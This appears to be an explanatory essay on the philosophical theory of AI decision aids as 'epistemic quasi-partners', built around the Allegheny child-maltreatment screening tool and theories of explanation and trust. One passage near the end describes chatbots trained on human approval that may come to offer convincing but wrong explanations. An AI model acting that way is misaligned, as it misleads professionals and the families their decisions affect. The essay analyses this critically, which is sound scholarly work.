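# Epistemic quasi-partnership: AI as a partner in decisions that cannot be a full partner

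## Decisions made with AI advice

An epistemic quasi-partner is an AI system that contributes expert information to a person's decision and that the person treats as if it were a partner, although it cannot share responsibility for the outcome. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, evidence and justified belief. Two philosophers in Munich, Dorsch and Deroy (2024), introduced the idea in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*. Dorsch and Moll (2024) then developed it into a theory in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*.

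The theory concerns AI decision support systems, which give a prediction or recommendation to a human who makes the decision. That person is normally a professional trained in the relevant field, such as medicine or social work, with little or no training in machine learning. Both papers cite the same real case, the screening of child maltreatment reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

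When a teacher or relative phones Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a call screener records the allegation and looks up the family in public records. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines administrative data on the people involved into a score from 1 to 20. If the call concerns several children, the screener sees only the highest score. The screener recommends for or against an investigation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The county introduced the tool in August 2016, and its Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still presents it as in use.

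State law requires an investigation whenever a call alleges physical or sexual abuse, so the tool's advice matters only for the other calls, about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up about 82 percent of referrals in the period after the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

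The county's current page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they trained the second version to predict a narrower outcome, whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years of the call. They used removal as a stand-in because nobody can observe true rates of maltreatment. As a check, they compared scores with hospital records and found that the odds of a hospital encounter for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls. The association was weaker for black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

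The second version uses 126 variables from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, together with the type of allegation. Each step on the scale covers five percent of the children referred, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top five percent by predicted risk of removal. In data from before the tool was introduced, only about half of the highest-risk children whose cases were investigated entered foster care within two years. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

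The case for such a tool rests on how screeners worked without one. They had the same records but had to find and weigh them by hand, which takes 30 to 60 minutes per referral. When the model's developers applied it to past referrals, they found that staff had turned away one in four of the children it would have flagged for investigation. Staff had also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and one percent of those investigations led to a placement. These figures measure risk by the model's own ranking, which favours the model somewhat, but the placements are real outcomes.

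The screener knows things that no county database holds. She has heard the caller, and she may suspect a motive, recognise a cultural misunderstanding, or notice that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. Dorsch and Deroy list all of these, drawing on a study of the tool's users. Custody disputes caused problems in the first version of the tool. It predicted new reports as well as removals, so a child in the middle of a dispute could score high merely because people kept phoning. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the prediction of new reports, partly for this reason. Old records raise a similar problem. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present.

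The first version of the tool labeled calls with a removal score above 18 "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override the label. The county puts the phrase in quotation marks for that reason in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Dorsch and Deroy incorrectly write that an investigation is mandatory once the score reaches a threshold. Supervisors followed the label in 61 percent of cases from December 2016 to November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

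The second version replaced the label with a "high-risk protocol", which applies to the 24 percent of calls where the score is above 17 and a child on the call is 16 or younger. Investigation is then the default, and a supervisor who decides against it must give a written justification. Another 4 percent of calls carry a recommendation not to investigate, and for the remaining 72 percent the county makes no recommendation beyond the score. Because supervisors can still decide against investigating high-risk calls, the score serves as advice. If investigation were mandatory, the score would decide those cases.

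The advice seems to shift decisions. In an evaluation the county commissioned, Stanford researchers Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 referred afterward. Staff became less likely to investigate low-scoring children and substantially more likely to investigate high-scoring ones, while the overall rate of investigation rose by only two percentage points. The county changed other screening rules at the same time, so not all of the shift can be attributed to the tool.

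Other places have adopted similar systems that differ in who sees the score and when. In the county that *Better Together?* (2025) examines, a team of workers first hears the full account of the call read aloud. One worker then looks up the score, and the team deliberates until everyone agrees.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A professional can misuse AI advice in two opposite ways. Algorithm aversion, a term Dorsch and Moll take from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), is rejecting what the system contributes despite knowing that it should bear on the decision. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. Dorsch and Moll trace the idea of appropriate reliance, or trust calibration, to Lee and See (2004). A professional relies appropriately to the degree that she follows the advice when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong.

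Suppose a tool gives a plain yes or no on 100 calls and is right on 80, while a screener working alone would be right on 70. They agree on 70 calls, with both right on 60 and both wrong on ten. On the 30 calls where they disagree, the tool is right on 20 and the screener on ten.

- Algorithm aversion: she keeps her own view in all 30 disagreements. She ends with 70 correct decisions and has thrown away 20 good pieces of advice.
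- Overreliance: she gives way in all 30. She ends with 80 correct decisions, but ten of her errors are ones she would have avoided alone.
- Appropriate reliance, imperfectly achieved: she gives way in 15 of the 20 cases where the tool is right, and holds firm in seven of the ten where she is. She ends with 82.

If she sorted the disagreements perfectly, she would reach 90, the most she could achieve with the advice, because both are wrong on the other ten calls. This can leave little room to improve on the tool. When the tool is better on average, a screener who always defers to it does better than one who never does. To beat the tool, she has to be right in more than half the cases where she overrules it. That requires distinguishing the disagreements where she is right from those where the tool is right, and if the tool gives only a yes or no, she can rely only on her own knowledge of the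 case.

The 39 percent of flagged calls that Allegheny's supervisors declined to investigate could reflect sound local knowledge or distrust, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) came closer by examining decisions in which the displayed score was wrong. As a group, the workers were able to use their discretion to compensate for the errors.

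For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny office, watching nine call screeners and four supervisors work and asking them to think aloud. How much the workers relied on the tool's score depended on four things: what they knew about the family that the model did not capture, what they believed about the tool's abilities compared with their own, organisational pressures and incentives, and a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what they were trying to decide. The tool still caused tension after half a decade of use. Some users had seen the score change on a second run with no obvious change in the inputs, which Dorsch and Deroy treat as a clear case of unreliability.

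Dorsch and Deroy conclude from studies of this kind that overreliance is not an issue with the Allegheny tool. That seems right for wholesale deference, and newer evidence from child welfare supports it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. They seldom changed a decision when a score differed from their own view. They explained such differences by saying that the algorithm emphasized historical data and didn't account for context.

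Those are often good reasons, but a worker can give them in every case, whether or not the missing context would have changed anything. Workers may therefore still be showing algorithm aversion, the opposite of overreliance. They may also rely too much on the advice in particular decisions even if they rarely defer to it overall, especially where rejecting it requires a written justification.

### Kinds of explanation

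A professional needs information beyond the advice itself to tell good advice from bad. Researchers in explainable AI develop ways to provide that information, and five of them recur in the debate about quasi-partners. The examples below all concern one invented call, which a tool has flagged as high risk.

- A feature graph is a chart, usually of bars, that shows how far each fact about the case pushed the output up or down. LIME and SHAP are two methods for working out the lengths of the bars. Here a long bar might stand for three earlier reports, and a short one in the other direction for the parents' lack of any jail record.
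- An if-then rule, of the kind that a method called Anchors generates, picks out a few facts that are enough, with high probability, for the output: if there were three or more reports in two years and the child is under four, then the risk is high.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the recommendation would change if a given fact were different. With one earlier report in place of three, the tool would not have flagged the call.
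- A prototype is a representative example from the data, which the user can compare with the case at hand, such as a past referral typical of those that the system rates as high risk.
- Confidence is the probability that the system assigns to this particular output being correct. It is calibrated if outputs given 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

The Allegheny score differs from all of these. It ranks a child against other children and does not state how likely the tool is to be right about this one. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a second version in which most calls produce a number on a bar that runs from green to red. For calls under the high-risk protocol, the screen instead shows the protocol's name and criteria. Neither display shows which records drove the result, so a screener cannot check whether the decisive record was, say, a string of calls from an angry former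 partner.

More detail would not automatically help her. Dorsch and Moll take up a 2017 complaint by Miller and colleagues, made under the heading "inmates running the asylum," that the people who build AI systems design the explanations for people like themselves. A list of 126 weighted variables works well for a developer, who wants to know whether a model behaves sensibly across thousands of cases and can change it if it does not. A call screener cannot alter the model and needs to decide whether to follow it for the one family in front of her.

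Feature graphs are a small example of the difficulty. To tell from such a graph how sure the system is, a user would have to add up the bars in both directions and see whether the total is close to zero. Someone who knows how the method works might think of doing that, but a social worker probably would not, and nothing in the graph suggests that she should.

A survey of Allegheny's call screeners in early 2017 also suggests that people can understand a tool without having grounds to rely on it. Ninety-four percent reported that they understood what the score predicted, and 89 percent that they understood the data behind it, but only half were confident that it could assess risk. The doubters' main complaint was that the score ignored individual circumstances, such as whether a family was already receiving services and doing better. The percentages represent few people, since there were only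 about two dozen staff positions, but general training in how the model worked had evidently not resolved doubts about particular families.

Dorsch and Moll therefore distinguish two tasks that often share a name. They use "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model's features, weights and other components produce its decisions, and "explainability" to mean turning that understanding into something a professional can use. They borrow the phrase "human-grounded explanations" from Doshi-Velez and Kim for explanations suited to that professional, along with the demand that researchers test them on people. The field has no standard measure of a good explanation, so researchers have often had to rely on their own intuitions as machine learning experts.

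## The theory of epistemic quasi-partnerships

Because the field has no standard measure of a good explanation, designers need another way to decide what a system should present to its user. Dorsch and Moll suggest thinking of the system as a knowledgeable colleague. It should give the professional whatever she would want to hear from a human partner who disagreed with her.

### Where the idea came from

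Dorsch and Deroy introduced the term "quasi-partner" near the end of a paper on whether developers should try to build AI that deserves moral trust. Moral trust is the expectation that someone will do the right thing for the right reasons. They argued that a call screener has no use for such a machine, because she needs to know whether its advice is correct, and a conscience would not help with that. They proposed "quasi-metacognitive" machines instead. Metacognition is a person's monitoring of her own thinking, and these machines similarly monitor their own performance and report how reliable a given output is. Such a machine becomes a quasi-partner when it communicates and explains its reliability to the human. Dorsch and Deroy reasoned that because AI advice often forms part of the final decision, the decision is in some sense collective and the system contributes to it. They added "quasi"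 because genuine partnership arguably requires joint responsibility.

Dorsch and Moll developed the idea into a theory in a September 2024 preprint. Dorsch wrote the text and Moll contributed the machine learning perspective. The theory later appeared as a chapter in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Springer collection of conference papers. Dorsch lists the chapter in *John's Research* as *Explainable AI for Decision Support Systems*, which omits "human-grounded" from the preprint's title.

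In April 2025, Peleška and Krutský (2025), in a piece titled *John Dorsch*, summarised a talk that Dorsch gave to their Responsible AI discussion group in Prague. They thought the model was especially promising for clinicians, legal analysts, engineers and public health officials. These professions extend well beyond child welfare, but people in all of them make high-stakes decisions and could use AI advice while remaining responsible for those decisions.

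### The premises and the conclusion

In the preprint the theory takes the form of a short argument:

- Premise 1: AI decision support systems are epistemic quasi-partners. They make "unique and expert contributions" to a decision, without the social responsibility of genuine partners.
- Premise 2: People perceive an epistemic partner, whether quasi or genuine, as epistemically trustworthy if it engages in sound epistemic practices when explaining its decisions.
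- Conclusion: People will perceive AI decision support systems as epistemically trustworthy if designers build them to engage in sound epistemic practices.

Trusting a source epistemically means accepting its claims because it is competent, without judging its character. Dorsch and Moll give exchanging reasons, testing claims against counterexamples, and asking or telling others how sure one is of a claim as examples of sound epistemic practices. They base their practical proposal, the RCC approach, on the same list. Under this approach, a system should give reasons, counterfactuals and its confidence with each recommendation.

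Premise 2 deserves close scrutiny because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the premises. Premise 2 already covers quasi-partners, and AI decision support systems are the only quasi-partners under discussion, so for these systems Premise 2 and the conclusion are the same claim. Premise 2 therefore needs support from outside the argument, either from experiments on AI explanations or from an analogy with human partners. Dorsch and Moll use both, reviewing the experiments and describing two hikers who disagree about a path.

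The claim is also strong because the word "if" means that sound practices guarantee perceived trustworthiness. Some professionals will distrust a system whatever information it provides. The caseworkers Wildeman studied could respond to any surprising score, even a well-explained one, by pointing out that the algorithm lacked context. A weaker claim, that sound practices make epistemic trust more likely, is easier to defend and is probably all the RCC approach needs.

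### A useful fiction

Dorsch and Moll use "quasi" to mean "as though". They call the partnership "a kind of fiction" and justify this fiction by how much it helps to explain. They write that these systems are in reality tools, because a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can hold socially responsible.

People often use fictions like this. A chess player may say the computer wants her queen. She does not believe the program wants anything, but talking this way helps her predict its next move.

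The fiction of partnership mainly helps designers decide what to leave out. A designer could show the screener any of the 126 variables behind an Allegheny score, with their weights. A human colleague who had studied the same records would mention only the two or three facts that had persuaded her, say what would change her mind, and admit any uncertainty. A designer who asks what a colleague would say therefore arrives at something close to the RCC approach.

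He could reach the same result without the fiction by checking whether the display supports each item on the list of sound epistemic practices. The partnership may then be just a convenient way to remember the list. Dorsch and Moll say a full defence of the fictional stance is beyond the scope of their paper.

Other philosophers have used similar language but are less confident that it solves anything. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, considers whether AI applications serve as "epistemic quasi-agents" in research although nobody can hold them accountable. On the view of science she discusses, researchers manage their dependence on one another through trust between responsible agents. A contributor that is not responsible for anything does not fit into that system, and calling it a quasi-agent does not solve this problem. Dorsch and Moll's case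 is easier because a professional makes the final decision and can answer for it.

Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI*, come closer to calling AI systems partners without the "quasi". They work on social explainable AI, in which system and user arrive at an explanation through dialogue, and expect people to start considering such systems partners as the systems grow more adaptive. If they are right, users may take the partnership literally, even if its theorists did not intend that.

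### Two hikers at a crossroads

Dorsch and Moll motivate the theory with a thought experiment. You and your partner are hiking through difficult mountain terrain. You know the landscape from long experience but have no technical training, while your partner is an expert in navigation technology who knows nothing about the terrain. You come to a crossroads and disagree about which path to take. Dorsch and Moll ask what you would need to hear from your partner before you could change your mind. In this analogy, you stand for the professional and your partner for the AI system.

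They answer that you would need three things. You would want reasons that bear on the terrain, so that you could judge whether the evidence supports your partner's choice. You would want to raise counterexamples and see how the recommendation changed. You would also want to know how confident your partner was.

Suppose your partner recommends the left path because the map shows a gentler slope. You know that a stream crosses that path and floods after rain, so you ask which way to go if the crossing is under water. She says you should go right in that case, but that she is 90 percent confident in the left path if the crossing is dry. You now know that the disagreement depends on whether the crossing is flooded, which you can check. If she had only said "left", you would have had to choose between her expertise and your own.

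The example gives good reason to think that experts who know different things need to exchange more than verdicts. It also fits the "total evidence" view of expert testimony, on which an expert's word adds to the listener's own reasons, because the hiker weighs the advice alongside what she knows about the stream. *Credible LLMs* (2025) describes the debate between this view and the "preemptionist" view, on which the expert's word replaces those reasons. It recommends the total evidence approach to AI advice as the only way to secure meaningful human control.

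However, the hiker is willing to listen partly because the story stipulates that the partner is an expert. If a stranger with a new gadget gave the same reasons and the same 90 percent figure, you would probably ask how often the gadget had been right on trails like this one. Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence help you use advice from someone you already have grounds to think competent, but they are much less useful as evidence of competence. Dorsch and Moll call their list non-exhaustive, so it could also include a track record.

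The partner in the thought experiment is also on the mountain. If the left path is dangerous, she will be in danger too, which gives you a reason to believe she has thought about it carefully. An AI system has no such stake in the outcome. The thought experiment is meant to support a claim about quasi-partners, but the person in it is a genuine partner. In a fairer version, the advice would come over a radio from someone who will never learn which path you took. The three kinds of information would still help you, but you might want more of them before giving up your own view.

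A further problem is that Dorsch and Moll want the partner's reasons to be relevant to the terrain, yet the partner knows nothing about it. In the story, the partner can still give such reasons because both people understand what a slope on a map means. A model's prediction may instead depend on a combination of variables that corresponds to nothing a social worker would recognise. Dorsch and Moll accept that this limits their theory to systems whose predictions can be explained in human terms.

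The story also begins with a disagreement, and that prompts you to ask questions. If both hikers favoured the left path and both were wrong, neither would have an obvious reason to ask about the stream. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the screener and the tool agreed on the wrong answer ten times. An explanation could expose some of those errors, but only if she examined it even when she agreed with the advice.

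Finally, what you need to hear is whatever would give you good reason to change your mind. But Dorsch and Moll turn the answers into hypotheses about what causes people to perceive a system as trustworthy, which is a psychological question. People often do not want the information they should want, and they are sometimes persuaded by things that should not persuade them. Testing the hypotheses that the thought experiment suggests therefore requires actual experiments.

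### Three rival theories

Dorsch and Moll compare their theory with three others that bear on what makes an explanation good for a professional. They set out each as two premises and a conclusion, largely in their own words. They also say they know of no philosophical defence of the theory of mental models, so a defender might well have put it differently.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves. As Dorsch and Moll reconstruct it, the mental-model theory, which they associate with Hoffman and colleagues (2018), holds that trust in a system requires a mental model of it, and that a good mental model consists of explanations of how the system generates its outputs. On this theory, people should perceive a system as trustworthy once they have those explanations.

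Dorsch and Moll object that this theory blurs their distinction between interpretability and explainability, because it requires the kind of explanation that suits developers. They add that people trust plenty of automation without knowing how it works. The theory also fits badly with the experiments they review, in which people responded well to confidence, counterfactuals and prototypes, none of which reveals a mechanism.

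Much of this depends on a narrow reading of the theory. Dorsch and Moll chose the phrase "how it generates outputs" themselves, because they found "how it works" too vague to assess. They also note that the theory's supporters judge explanations by how well they help users predict a system's outputs. By that test, counterfactuals belong in a mental model. A screener who learns that the tool would not have flagged a call with one earlier report can better predict what it will do with a similar family. The main result that Dorsch and Moll cite in favour of prototypes came from asking participants to predict the model's output after the inputs changed, so supporters of mental models can fairly claim it as evidence for their own view. They have more trouble accommodating confidence, because knowing that a system is 70 percent confident does little to help anyone predict its next recommendation.

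A second version of the theory holds that people will perceive a system as trustworthy if they have explanations of where its error boundary lies, that is, of when it fails. Bansal and colleagues (2019) define an error boundary as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the model's output *h(x)*, and returns "true" if that output is the correct action and "false" otherwise.

Dorsch and Moll reply that drivers rely on their cars without knowing the technical conditions under which the engine would fail to start. They also argue that the explanations people find helpful do not reveal error boundaries. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have approved her if she had earned 60,000 dollars instead of 50,000. The explanation would not show her why the system rejected an otherwise similar applicant who earned 55,000, or whether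 that rejection was a mistake.

These objections make the theory look weaker than it is. A professional who wants to follow advice only when it is right needs to know the error boundary, though drivers may trust their cars without knowing it. If a tool answers only yes or no, a screener who knew the whole boundary would follow the tool wherever *f* returned "true" and do the opposite everywhere else. She would get all 100 calls right, including the ten on which she and the tool had both been wrong.

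Nobody can have that knowledge, since it would mean already knowing the right answers, but a screener can estimate it. Calibrated confidence is such an estimate because it tracks how often *f* returns "true". Dorsch and Moll object that a confidence figure does not reveal why a system makes mistakes. But the definition from Bansal and colleagues concerns only whether an output is correct, so their theory does not have to supply causes. Dorsch and Moll's stronger objection is that the definition covers wrong outputs but not wrong confidence. A professional needs to know if a system that reports 95 percent confidence is right only 60 percent of the time, and the theory would have to be extended to include this fault.

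**Anthropomorphism.** To anthropomorphise a machine is to attribute human qualities to it. Dorsch and Moll take this theory from work such as Seymour and Van Kleek's 2021 study of voice assistants. It holds that people trust human behaviour when it is explainable, meaning rational, reasonable and justified, and that they treat AI systems as though they were human. They will therefore perceive a system as trustworthy if it explains itself as a person would.

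Dorsch and Moll grant that this theory explains the evidence. Humans state reasons in sentences, describe how sure they are and offer examples, and those kinds of explanation did well in the studies the paper reviews. They object to the theory on ethical grounds. A system that looks and talks like a person may gain trust through in-group bias, the tendency to favour those who resemble us, whether or not its advice is correct. Users may also credit it with abilities it lacks.

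This is a good reason not to design systems that way, but it does not show that the theory is false. People could trust AI explanations because they anthropomorphize AI, even if designers ought not to exploit that. Dorsch and Moll also limit the objection to human-like design that aims at trust "without any independent reasons". Explanations in ordinary sentences are easier to understand, which is an independent reason to write them that way.

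The two theories predict many of the same results, so the evidence can hardly favour one over the other. An experiment could distinguish them by giving every participant the same reasons, counterfactuals and confidence, but adding a name, a face and a first-person voice for half of them. If those additions raised trust, anthropomorphism would explain an increase that sound epistemic practices do not.

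### Appearing trustworthy and deserving reliance

The theory's conclusion is about how people perceive a system. Dorsch and Moll also claim that the RCC approach is an ethical way to design one, but for the design to be ethical, the system has to deserve people's reliance.

They start from the principle, which they think all four theories share, that an explanation's quality depends on its effect on trust calibration. To keep the argument concise, they then consider only one part of that effect, the change in perceived trustworthiness. This simplification matters because the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders.

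In the earlier example of 100 calls, a screener who always deferred to the tool made 80 correct decisions, and one who deferred selectively made 82. Suppose one style of explanation is so persuasive that a screener defers every time, while another helps her decide when to defer. If we judge explanations by how often she defers, as a sign of how trustworthy she finds the tool, the first style ranks higher, even though the second leads to better decisions.

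Dorsch and Moll close with the more careful claim that the RCC approach improves trust calibration "in accurate systems". If a system is accurate and professionals tend to reject its advice, then raising its perceived trustworthiness will usually improve their calibration. But the two premises don't guarantee accuracy. Dorsch and Deroy come closer to supplying this condition because they make reliability the goal, which they understand as consistent competence in both actual and relevant possible cases. The argument would be stronger if its claim were that a reliable system whose explanations and confidence are accurate helps a professional rely on it appropriately.

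A defender could say that the word "sound" already rules out badly calibrated confidence and false reasons. That reading protects the ethical claim, but it makes Premise 2 harder to believe. A screener sees a reason and a percentage on her display, but she cannot see whether the reason is the real one or the percentage is calibrated, so an unsound imitation would look just as trustworthy to her. *Caveat usor* (2023) argues more generally that users should never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed, because any judgement that it is trustworthy may be wrong. Epistemic trust should therefore come with some vigilance.

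Researchers could close some of the gap by measuring decisions as well as attitudes, but they seldom do. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) surveyed work from 2017 to 2025 on explaining systems that learn by trial and error, and found that studies rarely measured whether explanations improved decisions.

**Systems with nothing to add.** According to Premise 1, AI decision support systems in general make unique and expert contributions, but whether a particular system does so depends on who is using it. The Allegheny tool draws on records that screeners could already look up, so its contribution is to weigh them quickly and consistently across thousands of families. A tool that weighs the same few facts an experienced worker already considers, no more accurately than she does, might help a new recruit but add nothing to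 the experienced worker's decisions.

Premise 1 would be false for the supervisor, but she might still perceive the tool as trustworthy if its explanations were good. That would be worse than ignoring the tool, because she would count its agreement as independent support for her view when it had only processed the same information in the same way.

**Systems that could mislead.** Dorsch and Moll assume that the machine providing a reason cannot lie or intentionally mislead. This is reasonable for a statistical model like the one in Allegheny, which has no aims toward the person who reads its score. But an explanation can mislead without anyone intending it. Software might cite a parent's jail record when other variables had driven the score. Peleška and Krutský therefore want to add a fidelity condition requiring explanations to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

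The assumption is weakest for systems outside the theory's original scope. Moll and Dorsch describe the RCC approach as designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn a reward, and with some chatbots the reward comes from human approval. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that developers optimised for user experience in this way. If people reward explanations they find convincing, training will favour convincing explanations, including some that are wrong. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. Training then selects partly for perceived trustworthiness, which stops being good evidence that anyone should rely on the system.

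Moll and Dorsch have since applied the RCC approach to reinforcement learning. They distinguish methods that construct an explicit explanation from methods that offer visual or textual cues and leave the user to infer the reasoning. Their distinction adds to the kinds of explanation a system might provide, but a misleading reason can still mislead when the format changes.

### Who holds the fiction

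Dorsch and Moll describe the partnership as a helpful fiction for working out how best to explain what AI systems contribute to decisions. This suggests that the fiction is meant for designers and researchers. Yet Premise 2 is about how people perceive their partners, and here those people are the professionals who use the system. The theory therefore means something different depending on whether the designers and researchers or the professionals are supposed to think of the system as a partner.

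The theory has a good answer to its own charge against anthropomorphism if designers are the only people who hold it. A designer imagines a colleague, works out what the colleague would say, and builds a display that provides the same information. The screener sees a recommendation, a reason, a counterfactual and a percentage, and nothing encourages her to think that anyone is speaking to her. Dorsch and Moll's template for a system's output fits this reading because it is impersonal. It begins "The recommendation is to perform", whereas their human expert says "I am 90% confident". But on this reading, the partnership plays no part in causing the screener's trust. She relies on the system because the information is useful, and Premise 2 could omit the word "partner".

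If users hold the fiction too, the charge is harder to avoid. Dorsch and Moll argue that the "quasi" keeps a distance between human partners and machines, because it reminds us that a quasi-partner has no social responsibility. But a screener who has never read the theory, and whose software introduces itself as her partner, gets only the human-like part. Telling her that the partnership is fictional would remove the deception, but perhaps not the bias. People cry at films they know are invented, and a screener might warm to a friendly voice even when she knows it belongs to a program.

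Dorsch and Deroy themselves propose a rule that suggests keeping the fiction among designers. They write that scientific and policy communication should use "trustworthiness" only where it means more than reliability, because the word "trust" leads people to make moral judgements that do not apply to machines. "Partner" leads people to make similar judgements, so by the same reasoning, training materials for screeners should call the system a tool unless "partner" conveys something true that "tool" does not.

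The rule also causes some trouble for the theory's own vocabulary. Dorsch and Moll seem to use "epistemically trustworthy" to mean little more than "reliable as a source of information". They could reply that both words are needed because reliability belongs to the system, while epistemic trust is the user's attitude towards it. But they could make much the same point, with less risk of confusion, by talking about which systems people will perceive as reliable.

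Dorsch and Moll acknowledge a version of this worry. They note that trustworthiness may be a trait that only our peers or morally rational agents can have, and they ask whether trying to increase perceived trustworthiness in machines could itself be unethical, but they leave the question for another time. Postponing it is awkward because Dorsch and Deroy had already called developing morally trustworthy AI unethical, on the grounds that it promotes trust in something that cannot be trustworthy. The natural defence is that trusting an AI epistemically involves no claim about its character, so the objection does not apply. That defence works only if users keep the two kinds of trust apart, and whether they do is an empirical question.

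They also leave some practical matters open. The approach requires reliable confidence scores, which some systems cannot provide. They say only that the approach "could lead to mitigating algorithm aversion". Peleška and Krutský report that their group and Dorsch agreed on the need to ground the theory in specific fields and the constraints of particular models. The title of the next paper by Dorsch, Moll and Deroy, which Dorsch lists as forthcoming, keeps the distinction between epistemic and moral trust and adds "the Need for Collective Accountability".

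## Why an AI system cannot be a full partner

Dorsch and Deroy give only half a sentence to the idea that genuine partnership requires joint responsibility. Their reasons for thinking that a machine cannot share responsibility come earlier in the same paper, where they argue that AI cannot deserve moral trust. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A full partner in a decision shares responsibility for it.
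2. To be responsible for a decision, one has to be sensitive to moral norms as norms, which takes more than following rules.
3. Present AI systems lack that sensitivity.
4. Therefore, a present AI system can be a quasi-partner at most.

A norm here is a standard for how one ought to act, such as "keep your promises." The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to challenge.

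### Kinds of partnership

Dorsch and Deroy support their first premise with the taxonomy that Schmidt and Loidolt developed in *Interacting with Machines* (2023) to answer whether an artificial agent can be a partner. Engineers and researchers already call machines "teammates" and "partners", often without explaining why. Schmidt and Loidolt worry that calling a machine a partner implies that it has features it lacks. When we call a person a partner, we expect her to share some of our goals, honour our agreements and be capable of doing her part.

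They use "agent" broadly. A hammer or a wind-up toy is not an agent, but an electric toy car that steers by programmed rules is one in a very limited sense, because it controls part of what happens and can fail to do what its rules require. They sort interactions between humans and such agents by whether the two share a goal and whether humans have fully anticipated what the machine may do.

| Interaction | Shared goal | Machine's behaviour anticipated | Partnership |
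|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No, but each side takes account of what the other does | Fully or partly | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Fully | Weak |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | Not fully | Weak |
| Social partnership | Can take any of the forms above | Can take any of the forms above | Strong |

The Allegheny tool probably belongs under collaboration, since the county set the goal and the tool can only return a score or a protocol label. A chatbot that suggests options its developers never thought of would fall under cooperation. Schmidt and Loidolt would accept both as weak partners, so their "weak partner" and Dorsch and Deroy's "quasi-partner" cover roughly the same systems.

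Strong partnership depends mainly on what the participants are. They have to be generally on a par, as two people are when they intentionally do something together. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that a machine could meet the most demanding standard of autonomy, usually reserved for human persons, and still not be a partner in the strong sense. They mention Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots gain autonomy and use it to rebel against the humans they were built to serve.

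Their definition of social partnership does not mention responsibility, so the first premise needs a separate defence. Suppose two surgeons decide together to operate, and the patient dies because of a mistake in their shared reasoning. The family can demand an explanation from either surgeon, and neither can reply that she was only a source of information. If one of them did not have to answer for the decision, we would more naturally call her an adviser than a partner.

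Everyday usage of "partner" is looser than this. A ten-year-old can be her father's tennis partner, and police officers call their dogs partners, although nobody thinks the dog shares responsibility for an arrest. These are partners in an activity, whereas the theory is about partners in a decision, but the examples show that the word alone does not establish whether a partner must share responsibility. The first premise is therefore safest as a definition of "full partner", which leaves the substantive question of whether an AI system can be responsible for anything.

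### Four moral notions

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial systems can be moral agents in a minimal sense. Dorsch and Deroy borrow some of their definitions and distinguish four things that people might have in mind when they call a machine moral:

- Moral agency is being the source of a moral action. On a minimal reading, anything that produces morally significant consequences has it.
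- Moral accountability is the capacity to change one's behaviour to correct a moral wrong.
- Moral responsibility is being open to moral evaluation, that is, to praise and blame, and acting from the right kind of mental state.
- Moral rationality is being constrained by moral reasons, so that one does the right thing because it is right.

The Allegheny tool already has moral agency in the minimal sense, because its scores affect which families the county investigates. Dorsch and Deroy think it also has a thin form of accountability. If it learned to discount the repeated reports that parents make in custody disputes, it would have corrected a moral mistake. They point out that statistical models routinely use their errors to adjust their predictions.

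In Allegheny, however, the developers, not the tool, dealt with the problem. Even if the tool had adjusted itself, as Dorsch and Deroy say, it would only have become a more reliable tool.

Dorsch and Deroy's second premise is that responsibility presupposes moral rationality. When we blame a colleague for carelessness, we want her to see what she did wrong and to care about it next time. They argue that the purpose of moral evaluation is to shape a person's conscience in this way and bring her values closer to shared ones. A system with no awareness of right and wrong has no conscience to shape, so on their view blaming it would be a conceptual mistake.

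The conclusion that AI cannot be responsible is widely shared, though not always for this reason. Buddeberg writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that the majority position is that AI systems lack freedom, the ability to act on reasons, and higher-level intentionality (thoughts about thoughts, such as a belief about what someone else wants). Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, go further and deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a risk score well but a general-purpose chatbot less well, since users give the chatbot a new task in every conversation.

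### Norms have to be felt or understood

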